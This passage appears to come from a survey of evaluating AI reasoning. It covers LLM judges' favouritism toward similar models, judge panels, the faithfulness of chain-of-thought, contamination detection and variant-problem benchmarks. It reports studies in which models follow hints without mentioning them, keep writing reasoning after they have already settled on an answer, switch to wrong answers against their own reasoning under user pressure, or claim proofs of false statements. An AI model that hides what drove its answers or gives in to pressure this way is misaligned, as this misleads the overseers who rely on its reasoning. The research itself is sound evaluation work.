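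If two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, both would be right on 49% of the questions by chance. They would also pick the same wrong option on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), for a total expected agreement of 52%. If they agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

Nine judges marked free-form answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine accepted more answers from models similar to themselves, and this pattern held after the researchers controlled for each candidate's accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

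These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that nobody has yet made a model less similar to a judge without also changing the model's ability. They probably arise because a judge accepts mistakes that it would have made itself. A correct reference solution is probably the best protection, because it gives the judge something else to compare the answer with.

Choosing a judge from another developer may protect less against shared errors as models become more accurate. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues also found this pattern.

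A judge with a different design doesn't necessarily make different errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, with three inexpensive language model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The test material included essays, dialogues and chat replies that people had graded. For each decision model, they took its 84 most confident wrong verdicts and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items.

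| Decision model | Language model verdicts that repeat its error | Expected if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

The expected share is high because judges often err in the same direction on a given criterion, such as by grading essays too low. Confident errors are also an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors, the repeats exceeded the expected share by 19 to 34 points on six of the seven sets with graded scales, and by 9 points on the seventh.

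Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the human labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human graders, 62 were on items where the graders disagreed among themselves. The graders may also have followed conventions that the judges were not given. On all seven sets, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On the chat replies, for example, their average weighted kappa was 0.66 with each other and 0.31 with the labels. Agreement between judges from different developers is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

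### What several judges are worth

Averaging the grades of several judges reduces their random errors, but it does so much less if they tend to make the same errors. If m judges have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of judges has a correlation of ρ between its errors, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent judges:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7 independent judges. A hundred would be equivalent to slightly less than 2. If the correlation were 0.2, five judges would be equivalent to 2.8. The formula covers only random errors, not a bias that all the judges share.

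Rao and Callison-Burch also combined their judges into panels by taking the middle verdict, but no panel was significantly more accurate than its best single judge. Passing a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model saved money but gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the cut-off for "uncertain" chosen in hindsight.

### A panel that did better than its members

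*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a panel that looks for faulty steps, using the 200 expert-marked solutions in Hard2Verify. Each judge first works alone, listing the faults it finds with the step, the severity and a quotation as evidence. To reach a verdict, either a model with access to the solution checks and merges the lists, or the judges discuss their findings under a moderator that sees only the discussion.

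The score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps that the judge catches and the share of correct steps that it passes. A harmonic mean is low if either share is low, so a judge can't score well by flagging everything.

| Judge or panel | Score | Cost of 200 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | $79.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | not reported |
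| GPT-OSS-120B, best of three runs | 69.3 | not reported |
| Three runs of GPT-OSS-120B, merged | 80.3 | $6.50 |
| Three runs of GPT-OSS-120B, with discussion | 82.3 | $12.35 |
| Five models including GPT-5.4, with discussion | 84.4 | not reported |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | not reported |

Three runs of a cheap open-weight model beat Claude Opus 4.6 at less than a sixth of the cost. They did not beat GPT-5.4, and adding four other models to GPT-5.4 made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 alone scored 85.3 with the original benchmark's shorter prompt, higher than any panel, though the margin of error is about 3 points. A panel is therefore a cheap substitute for the best judge, but it does not improve on it.

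Pooling every fault that any judge had found gave most of the gain, and did better than discussion for two of six panels, so discussion isn't the main reason for the gain. Using different models can't be the main reason either, since three runs of one model were enough. A majority vote on each step scored 9 to 26 points below discussion.

A single judge's main weakness on this task is that it overlooks faults. When Claude Opus 4.6 objected to a step, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it caught only 62.5% of the faulty steps. Suppose three judges each have a 60% chance of noticing a fault, independently of one another. Pooling their findings catches the fault 94% of the time, because only one judge has to notice it. A majority vote needs two, so it catches the fault only 65% of the time. The middle verdict in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch works like a majority vote, which may partly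 explain why those panels gained nothing.

The four mixed panels caught between 71% and 87% of the faulty steps, less than 94%, because judges overlook many of the same faults and combining judges cannot recover a fault that all of them miss. Some of the loss also comes from findings discarded during merging or discussion.

Pooling also collects every judge's false alarms. The panel of five smaller open-weight models caught 77% of the faulty steps after discussion, but its published accuracy implies that it also objected to about 15% of the sound ones. These false alarms add up over a whole proof, so anyone using the panel to pass or fail whole proofs should first test it on proofs that experts consider sound. On DeltaBench, a set of longer reasoning traces from several subjects, three runs of GPT-OSS-120B with discussion had a much smaller lead over Claude Opus 4.6, scoring 61.5 to its 58.4.

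### Choosing a judge

Which judge is best depends on whether the evaluator wants to rank candidates or estimate how many of their solutions are sound. Suppose half of the solutions from each of two candidates, X and Y, are sound, and every judge accepts all the sound ones. A strong judge related to X also accepts 12% of X's unsound solutions and 8% of Y's, while a weaker, unrelated judge accepts 25% of both. The related judge reports that 56% of X's solutions and 54% of Y's are sound. These estimates are close to the true 50%, but they put X ahead when the two are equal. The unrelated judge reports 62.5% for both, which correctly ranks them as equal but overestimates each by 12.5 percentage points.

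If the candidates are close in score, it makes sense to exclude the judge's own model and its family from the ranking, or to have another judge grade them. If the judge is clearly the most accurate available and the evaluator mainly wants to know whether proofs are sound, excluding it as judge because it is related to a candidate may do more harm than good. In both cases, a checked reference solution and a specific marking scheme should reduce the favouritism.

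Measuring the judge's error rate separately for each candidate can help correct for favouritism, but small differences will not show up in a small expert-graded sample. With 100 unsound solutions from each candidate, the difference between error rates of 12% and 8% is well within the margin of error, and only gaps of about 10 points or more can be detected reliably.

A second judge from another developer is a cheaper way to find which solutions experts should check. Suppose judge A's scores are 3 points higher than judge B's for most candidates, but 9 points higher for models from A's own family. The extra 6 points could come from A favouring that family or from B being too harsh on its way of writing. Experts should then read the solutions from that family that A accepted and B rejected, without knowing which judge gave which verdict. They should also read some that both judges accepted,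 since an error shared by both would otherwise go unnoticed.

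## What written reasoning shows about how an answer was reached

Suppose two candidates submit, word for word, Solution A, the short proof that a + b ≥ 2√(ab). One candidate saw this proof thousands of times in training and reproduces it. The other never saw it, tries several expressions until one works, and submits only the clean version. The judge reads the same text both times, so it can't tell which candidate remembered the proof. A better marking scheme or more judges wouldn't help.

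Most submissions aren't identical, so the text could still contain some sign of whether a solution was recalled. But a feature of the text is evidence of recall only if it is more common in recalled solutions than in others. Suppose a candidate recalls half of its proofs, and sudden jumps to the result appear in 30% of those and 10% of the rest. Finding a jump then raises the probability that a proof was recalled from 50% to 75%, while finding none lowers it only to 44%.

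*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), about the US law school admission test, takes the optimistic view that the thinking trace shows whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or merely arrived at it. That would be true only if models wrote visibly different text when recalling an answer than when reasoning to one.

### Reasoning written for a planted answer

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted false memories in models with up to 32 billion parameters so that they could study answers whose origin they knew. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, trained it to associate each with a wrong answer, and then let it reason as usual. Models sometimes gave the planted answer and wrote reasoning that led to it. This was more common in small models than in large ones, and more common in models that had learned by imitating a stronger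 model's reasoning than in those trained by reinforcement learning.

Planted wrong answers affected responses to mathematics and logic questions the least, but still affected them. In one test on these questions, the researchers also inserted into the reasoning a remark pointing to a different wrong answer. An 8-billion-parameter model chose each of the two wrong answers 38% of the time.

A good judge could catch many of these cases, because an argument for a wrong answer must contain an error. But a model that recalls the right answer can write a derivation with no errors for the judge to find.

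The planted memory was easier to detect inside the network. Wang and colleagues copied the activity of a selected 5% of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, from the original model into the altered one. This restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads.

In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a related signal, which is how early in its layers a model settles on the digits of its answer. The model settled earlier on problems whose text it could complete word for word. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a detector built on this signal flagged 95.6% of those problems and 5.6% of problems published after the model's release. When the researchers rephrased the problems, the detector flagged 63.1% and 2.2%.

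The two groups of problems came from different sources, which could explain part of the difference. But when He and colleagues trained a model on a set of target problems, the detector flagged up to 45.1% of them, compared with 2.2% before training, so exposure produces some of the signal. Both methods need access to the model's internal activity, which an evaluator who only receives text doesn't have.

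### Measuring the effect of one step

Even if a model did work out its answer, the judge may not be able to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give an example from a competition geometry problem. The model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and will check again. Later it writes that it may have given point A the wrong coordinates. Both read like routine self-checks. The first check had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

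The researchers measured these effects by resampling:

1. Cut the response off just before a step and have the same model continue from there 50 times.
2. Count the share of continuations that end in the original final answer. This share estimates the *value* of the text so far.
3. Do the same from just after the step. The change in value is the step's *advantage*.

In symbols, where s is the text before the step and a is the step,

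advantage(s, a) = value(s followed by a) − value(s)

For the check of point A, the difference is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. The researchers can also count continuations that end in the *correct* answer, which measures whether a step helped the model solve the problem.

With only 50 continuations on each side, two values can easily differ by 0.2 by chance. Du and colleagues therefore looked for stretches of reasoning where the value stays level, and pooled the continuations within each stretch. They call a step *consequential* if there is at least a 95% probability that it shifts the value by more than 0.1, and if they can attribute the shift to that one step. They identified consequential steps using half of the continuations, and the other half confirmed 97% to 99% of those steps.

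The main data were responses from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to 180 mathematics problems, with 10 responses per problem and thinking mode off. In the smallest model's responses, about 2% of the steps were consequential. The researchers also ran that model on three of the six problem sets with thinking mode on.

A step with zero advantage can still be essential to the argument. Solution A fails without the line (√a − √b)² ≥ 0, so a marking scheme should give points for it. But if a model writes that line in every continuation, the model's chance of success is already close to 1 before the line appears, and the line's advantage is about zero. Advantage also depends on which model is writing, since a weaker model might write the same line only one time in ten. A judge that sees only the text has no information about how often the model would write the line.

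### Can a judge find the steps that mattered?

Du and colleagues used four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters as judges. They gave each judge the problem, the correct answer, the full response and one step at a time, and asked for that step's advantage. They also trained versions of these models, which they call *critics*, on the resampling results.

The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that are consequential, averaged as the judge works down its ranking. A random ranking scores about 0.02, because about 2% of steps are consequential. Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of continuations. To estimate this *noise ceiling*, the researchers ranked the steps using half of the continuations and took the labels from the other half.

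| Ranking of steps | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | about 0.02 |
| Best judge without special training | 0.065 to 0.080 |
| Trained critics, responses with a correct answer | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Trained critics, responses with a wrong answer | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 |

The critics were much better at finding consequential steps in responses that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong responses, compared with 8% to 16% in correct ones. This may be partly because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which a critic can spot without following the argument. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to notice than the idea that solved a problem.

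These judges are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The untrained judges improved with size, from 0.021 for the smallest to 0.065 for the best on the main test problems, so a stronger judge would probably do better. But larger critics were hardly better than small ones, which fits the idea that much of the missing information isn't in the text. The result is about judging a step's effect on the answer, and judges may not be as bad at deciding whether a step is sound.

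### Likely to be right from the first step

Du and colleagues also tracked how likely each response was to end in the correct answer. They call a response "high throughout" if, at every step including the first, the model was clearly more likely than not to get the answer right. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, thinking raised the share of such responses from 24% to 61%. Without thinking, increasing the model's size from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters raised it from 25% to 39%. They conclude that thinking and size help mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it starts to respond.

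That conclusion seems too strong. The chance of success at the first step comes from letting the model continue and reason as it normally would. Someone who can reliably multiply 17 by 24 on paper has a high chance of success before writing anything, but doesn't yet know that the answer is 408. An easy problem gives the same pattern as a remembered one, so a high starting chance is not evidence of recall.

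Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers left out the 19% of thinking responses with more than 600 steps, because including them would have taken too much computation. Those were probably responses to harder problems. Even if none of them were high throughout, the share with thinking would fall from 61% to about 49%, still roughly twice the share without it. Nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for much larger models.

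### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test *faithfulness*, or how far written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, by adding a known influence to the prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

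Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models followed such cues without mentioning them. That same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. They found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave six types of hint to models trained to reason. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

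In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six types of hint. The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). This share depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also varied with the type of hint, averaging only 53.9% when the hint was a user's opinion.

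Different ways of deciding what counts as a mention give different results, so the higher figures don't show that models have become more open since 2025. Young reports that three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. On hints that appealed to a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, hardly better than chance. A hint test that uses a language model to read the reasoning therefore needs its own check against human readers.

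It also matters which text the judge reads. A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking traces but only about 28.6% of the final answer texts. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognised. A more ordinary explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of what came before it. Either way, a judge given only the final text will miss many of the mentions.

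Even when a model's reasoning mentions a hint, the rest of the reasoning may not influence the answer. Du and colleagues gave the small thinking model 100 personal stories in which most online readers thought the author was in the wrong. The model sided with the author in 37% of cases without a hint, and in 95% when the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong. The share of responses containing a consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it.

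In one response, the model weighed the story at length and then cited the expert. A hint test would count this as faithful, but resampling showed that the model was almost certain to side with the author from the start and that the weighing didn't change its answer.

Hint tests also largely fail to check whether a model discloses that it remembered a solution from training. The model can quote a hint because it is in the prompt, but it may be unable to tell whether an idea came from a test problem it saw in training. A candidate that mentions 90% of planted hints may therefore still never mention that it remembered a solution.

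### Reasoning that continues after the model has settled on an answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how early a model's final answer could be identified from its internal activity and from its written reasoning. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict the final answer from the internal activity. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning so far and name the answer if the text had committed to one. When the probe could predict the answer long before Gemini could name it, the model had kept writing without stating the answer its internal activity already indicated.

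On MMLU, where many questions ask for a fact, DeepSeek-R1 often kept reasoning when a probe could already predict its final answer. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident from the start and stayed so throughout. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the final answer hardly changed.

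The pattern was different on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy improved over the response. A figure near 0 means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the network reaches it. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind the network's answer on the harder questions too.

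In theory, written reasoning is more likely to reflect how a model reached its answer when the problem is hard. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a transformer, the usual design of a language model, performs a fixed number of operations in each pass, which produces one piece of text. A search of unknown length doesn't fit into one pass, but the model can spread it over many by writing down intermediate results. If a problem is new to the model and needs a long chain of dependent steps, the model probably does part of its reasoning in the text. However, a model that remembers the solution doesn't need the search, so an evaluator can use this argument only with some reason to think that the problem is new to the model.

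Early confidence doesn't prove that a model recalled the answer either, since it could have computed the answer without writing down the steps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes answered school mathematics problems correctly with no written reasoning, and it changes the questions to distinguish recall from hidden computation.

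Backtracking and sudden realisations are sometimes good signs that a model is really working on a problem. In one response to a question about Python, the probe's prediction switched away from the Python 2 answer around the time the model wrote that Python 3 behaves differently. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such turning points occur almost exclusively when the model is uncertain, but their counts on MMLU show a weaker pattern. Turning points made up 2.0% of the steps in responses where the probe was highly confident throughout and 4.5% in the others. If both kinds of response were equally long, about a quarter of all turning points would come from the confident ones. A judge that gives credit for "wait, let me check that" will often reward a stylistic habit.

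A model can also give a different answer from the one its reasoning reached. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, had a simulated user challenge a model's correct answers for eight rounds without offering new evidence. Qwen3-32B eventually switched to a wrong answer on 12% of general-knowledge questions and 17.5% of harder ones. In about half of those cases, its reasoning at the first switch still concluded that the original answer was right. For example, when the user asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsillar tissue is found, the model again concluded in its reasoning that option C was correct, but answered D.

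Benchmarks rarely put candidates under such pressure, so this mismatch is probably much less common in ordinary tests. The possibility of a mismatch is still a reason to report how often the final answer and the reasoning disagree.

### A skipped analysis as a sign of recall

In one coding study, the text of a response seemed to offer a simple sign of recall. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, five times each in separate sessions. A simple classifier labelled a response "no reasoning" if it started immediately with the code change and was under 300 tokens long, and counted it as full reasoning if it started with a phrase such as "Looking at" or "The issue is". All 15 trials on problems that Song considered contaminated were labelled "no reasoning", and all 30 others were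 counted as full reasoning.

The 45 trials provide much less evidence than their number suggests, because the five attempts at each problem are not independent. The study effectively compares three problems with six. Song acknowledges that it is circular to test the classifier on the same data used to detect contamination, and that the result needs checking on other problems and models.

The labels are a bigger problem, because nobody knew from the training data which solutions the model had seen. Song calculated a contamination score instead:

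score = 0.5 × similarity to the official fix + 0.3 × similarity of the attempts to each other + 0.2 × (1 − spread)

The spread here is how much the similarity to the official fix varies between attempts. A problem with a score of at least 0.6 counted as contaminated. Five identical attempts automatically add 0.5 to the score, so a similarity of only 0.2 to the official fix is enough to reach the threshold. Five of the six problems labelled genuine had a similarity above 0.2 and were not labelled contaminated because the model varied its answers.

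A bug with one short, obvious fix, or a bug report that contains the solution, would also produce identical attempts with little analysis. Song cites an earlier audit that found the solution in the report or its comments for about a third of successful fixes. Song also notes that the "contaminated" responses came about three times as fast, but short responses take less time whatever their origin.

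One of the three contaminated problems doesn't fit the published rule. Its responses averaged 473 tokens, above the limit of 300, and the model's fix had a similarity of only 0.28 to the official one. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution. If the token counts are comparable, the rule would miss most or all of that problem's five trials.

The two remaining problems are more convincing. The model reproduced the official fix exactly for one and almost exactly for the other, five times each, and other models had reportedly reproduced both fixes before. However, the match with the official fix is the evidence here, and the missing analysis adds little to it. This sign would also disappear if a candidate wrote some analysis before every answer, as the models with planted memories did.

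### What to ask a judge and what to test another way

Nwadike and colleagues recommend evaluating the validity and faithfulness of reasoning separately. A judge can assess validity by reading the text, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the model that wrote it.

| Question about a solution | Can a judge answer it from the text? | What the evaluator should add |
|---|---|---|
| Does each step follow? | Yes | A marking scheme and expert checks of the judge |
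| Does the argument cover every case? | Yes, but less reliably | A reference solution or a list of required points |
| Does it rely on invented facts or theorems? | Yes | The problem statement and a way to look up sources |
| Did the model recall the solution? | No | New or altered problems |
| Did a particular step change the answer? | No | Resampling, or access to the model's internal activity |

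The "yes" answers depend on the judge's accuracy. Fluent reasoning can sway a judge, and judges can overlook missing steps, as the C2-Faith study showed. These errors concern what is in the text, so an expert can correct them by reading it. But neither a judge nor an expert can tell where a flawless proof came from by reading it.

Sometimes a candidate writes that it recognises a problem and remembers the answer. Such a statement may be mistaken, but it is worth recording as a reason to check the problem for contamination. The lack of one is only weak evidence that the candidate didn't remember the answer, since a model can use a memory without mentioning it. An evaluator who has only graded the written proofs can therefore report that 80% of them are sound, but not that the candidate worked out 80% of the problems.

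## Test designs that separate reasoning from recall

To tell whether a candidate worked out its solutions or recalled them, an evaluator has to choose suitable problems. One kind is a problem whose solution first appeared after the candidate's training ended, so the candidate can't have memorised it. Another is a well-known problem changed slightly so that the usual solution is wrong, which a candidate that only remembers that solution should fail. The judge's grading errors can make the effect of memory look larger or smaller than it is.

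### Problems newer than the training data

Competitions are a convenient source of new problems because their release dates are public. *MathArena* (2025) tested models on contest problems as soon as they appeared. It found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, an older US contest with numerical answers. On proofs for the 2025 IMO, the best models scored slightly less than 40%. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, no model had initially done well on the USAMO a few months earlier.

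Models from 2026 do far better. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the 2026 IMO, whose problems were released after all five models' training cutoffs. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest, so memorised solutions to those six problems can't explain its result.

New problems don't make the judge more accurate, though. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that officially entered the same contest and scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Two model-based evaluations had marked its proofs of Problems 3 and 6 as correct, but the official graders gave each proof only one point. The paper attributes the error to a blind spot that model judges share.

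*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that MathArena has since retired its competition sets because the best models solve most of the problems and the sets may be contaminated. Its ArXivMath benchmark now uses questions from recent research papers. In the current version, GPT-6 Astra looks for suitable papers, writes a question from each, and checks that the question is self-contained, has a single answer and doesn't give that answer away. A person then reviews it. A monthly edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human work, and MathArena drops it after three months. Candidates can run code but can't use the internet, where they could find the source papers.

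MathArena also compares each model's scores on editions from before and after the model's release. Dekoninck and colleagues report that these scores are almost always very consistent, which suggests little contamination. But a single edition has only about 50 questions, too few for a precise check. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 64.2% in September to 45.7% in October, while four other models fell by 1 to 7 points. Chance alone could produce a drop almost as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

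The First Proof project uses research problems whose solutions nobody has published. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), mathematicians contributed ten problems, which four AI systems tried to solve. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), at least two specialists refereed each of the 39 submissions, and seven problems got at least one proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A third batch followed in October 2026, with 30 experts and negative scores for incorrect proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called ProofCouncil solved nine of the third batch's ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. The two batches used different problems and scoring, so their results can't be combined into one success rate.

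### Why a new problem can have a familiar solution

Suppose a contest asks for the largest C such that 9a + 4b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. The method of Solution A solves this problem even if it has never been published. Since (3√a − 2√b)² ≥ 0, we get 9a + 4b ≥ 12√(ab), with equality at a = 4, b = 9, so C = 12. A candidate that knows the method only has to put in new numbers. Nwadike and colleagues use the term "task contamination" for cases where the training data contained many problems of the same kind, but not the test problem itself.

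Recall can also help systems solve research problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the systems in the second batch were particularly good at finding obscure references and applying well-worn techniques to new problems. One system succeeded with a strategy that the people who set the problem had considered but found too tedious to pursue. In the third batch, GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and one other system could search the web, where related papers were available but the finished proofs were not.

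MathArena's original procedure partly addressed this by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the full source paper and discarding any question whose answer could reasonably be inferred from the earlier work cited there. This removes questions with predictable answers, but a question with a surprising answer can still be solved by a standard method. A model therefore can't have memorized the particular solution to a new problem, but it may already be familiar with the method.

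### Building a variant

A *variant problem* is a test problem altered so that a remembered answer no longer fits. The simplest change is to replace the names and numbers. GSM-Symbolic does this for school mathematics by turning each problem into a template. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 1,000 such problems in their original and modified forms. When it reasoned in words, its accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points. A model that relied on stored answers would have lost much more accuracy, but one that had learned the type of problem would not.

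In *ReverseMath* (2026), one model hides a value in the original problem and rewrites the problem so that this value becomes the answer. Another model checks that the new problem has exactly one solution, that this solution matches the hidden value, and that the text doesn't reveal it. The inequality above could become "The largest C for which 9a + kb ≥ C√(ab) always holds is 12. Find k." The answer is 4, and a candidate that replies "12" has probably recognised the original problem.

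These variants have short answers that a program can check. For a proof, the change has to make the remembered argument fail. Solution C began by writing n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1). A variant could ask for a proof that 6 divides n³ + 5n. The old factorisation does not equal this new expression, since for n = 1 the expression is 6 and the product is 0. But the claim is still true, because n³ + 5n is the old product plus 6n. A candidate that applies the old proof to the new expression will make a false statement in its first line.

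The variant also has to be about as hard as the original, or a lower score would show nothing about memory. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that changing a problem's numbers tests memorisation but also alters the mathematics, so it changes only the text. This keeps the mathematical difficulty the same, but a remembered answer is still correct.

A better check is to give both versions to a solver that can't have seen the original, such as an older model whose training ended before the problem appeared. Suppose that model solves 50% of the originals and 40% of the variants, while the candidate solves 80% and 60%. About half of the candidate's 20-point drop could then be due to the variants being harder. This is a rough estimate, since the same change in difficulty can affect the scores of weak and strong models by different amounts. People can also serve as the comparison, as long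 as different people solve the two versions.

### False statements as variants

Among recent tests, MathArena's BrokenArXiv comes closest to combining mathematical variants with a judge that reads more than the final answer. The first editions altered true statements from new papers so that they contradicted the papers. Newer editions use earlier claims, such as conjectures, that a paper has disproved. The candidate is asked to try to prove the false statement, for example that a certain kind of finite group exists in which two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17.

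The model is asked to prove a false statement, so any claimed proof must be wrong, and the judge doesn't have to find the error in a research-level argument. The judge gives 0 points for claiming a proof, 1 for proving a different statement without saying so, 2 for admitting to changing the statement or failing to prove it, and 3 for pointing out that the statement is false. The judge and a human grader agreed on 95 of 100 sampled responses, and three of the five disagreements were the human grader's mistakes.

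GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses to the August 2026 edition. It recognised the statement as false in 77 and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91. Gemini 4 Argon answered 82.5% of that month's ArXivMath questions correctly but scored 54.2% on this edition, less than the 66.7% that a candidate would get by always giving up. A high score for correct answers is therefore a poor guide to whether a candidate will claim a proof it doesn't have.

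Honesty about failure is useful, but it isn't the same as reasoning. All the statements are false, so under this scoring a candidate that calls every one false would get full marks. To test reasoning with this design, an evaluator should mix in true statements and require a valid refutation of the false ones. The evaluator would then have to check whether the refutations are valid, which is the hard work that the original scoring avoids.

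### Rewording the question

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested whether models depend on the familiar wording of MMLU. They had GPT-4o write two new versions of about 100 questions from six subjects. One used entirely different words, and the other referred to people and things indirectly, as in "the emperor who lost at Waterloo" instead of "Napoleon". Six models answered the original questions and both new versions.

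Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases and to 54.5% on the indirect versions, a drop of 7.0 points. The indirect versions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. With about 16 questions per subject, this means each model got roughly three more questions wrong in each of the two, on average.

The average drop of 7.0 points is probably too low. The study's results by subject give an average drop of 11.5 points, although both averages should cover the same answers. Two scores on the original questions seem to cause the difference, 58.8% for GPT-4o and 52.9% for GPT-4o mini. All the other scores by model correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 96, while these two correspond to 10 and 9 out of 17, so they may come from only some of the questions.

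Even a larger drop wouldn't show how much the models had memorised. An indirect reference adds a step, because the model has to work out who lost at Waterloo before answering. That could lower accuracy even for a model that had never seen the original question. Reddy and Karmakar report no test of whether the versions were equally difficult, and errors in GPT-4o's rewriting could also have lowered the scores. They say the large drops in law and ethics match the results of a web search for the questions, but the search found the most overlap in science and technology subjects and the least in the humanities. The study tested models from 2024 and 2025, so its figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

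### Adding a distraction

For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems and kept them private. Each problem had a second version with an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, that changed neither the answer nor the reference solution. Thirty-eight models answered both versions, with and without a request to explain their answers. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

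When models had to explain their answers, the share of responses whose reasoning matched the reference solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. But the share whose answers followed from their stated reasoning hardly changed, going from 85.9% to 84.6%. A judge that checked only for internal consistency would have missed almost all of the drop.

Grok 4.3 graded every response, and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 2,750 of them, agreeing on 97.6%. Akimitsu excluded both judges from the candidates, so neither graded its own answers. However, the candidates did include Grok Multi-Agent, which is from the same developer as Grok 4.3.

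The problems were private, so the candidates couldn't have memorised their solutions, and the results are good evidence of performance on unseen problems. But adding an irrelevant passage is a weak test of recall. The passage didn't change the answer, so a remembered answer would still have been correct, and irrelevant information can also mislead people who reason. The experiment therefore shows that models are easily distracted. Adding a passage that changes the answer would be a better test of memory.

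### Asking for the test question itself

Another approach tests the candidate's memory directly. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed twelve models only the four answer choices of a medical exam question and asked them to write the question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each model's question tested the same thing as the original. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded on 26.8% of 2,576 questions, and the weakest on 9.3%.

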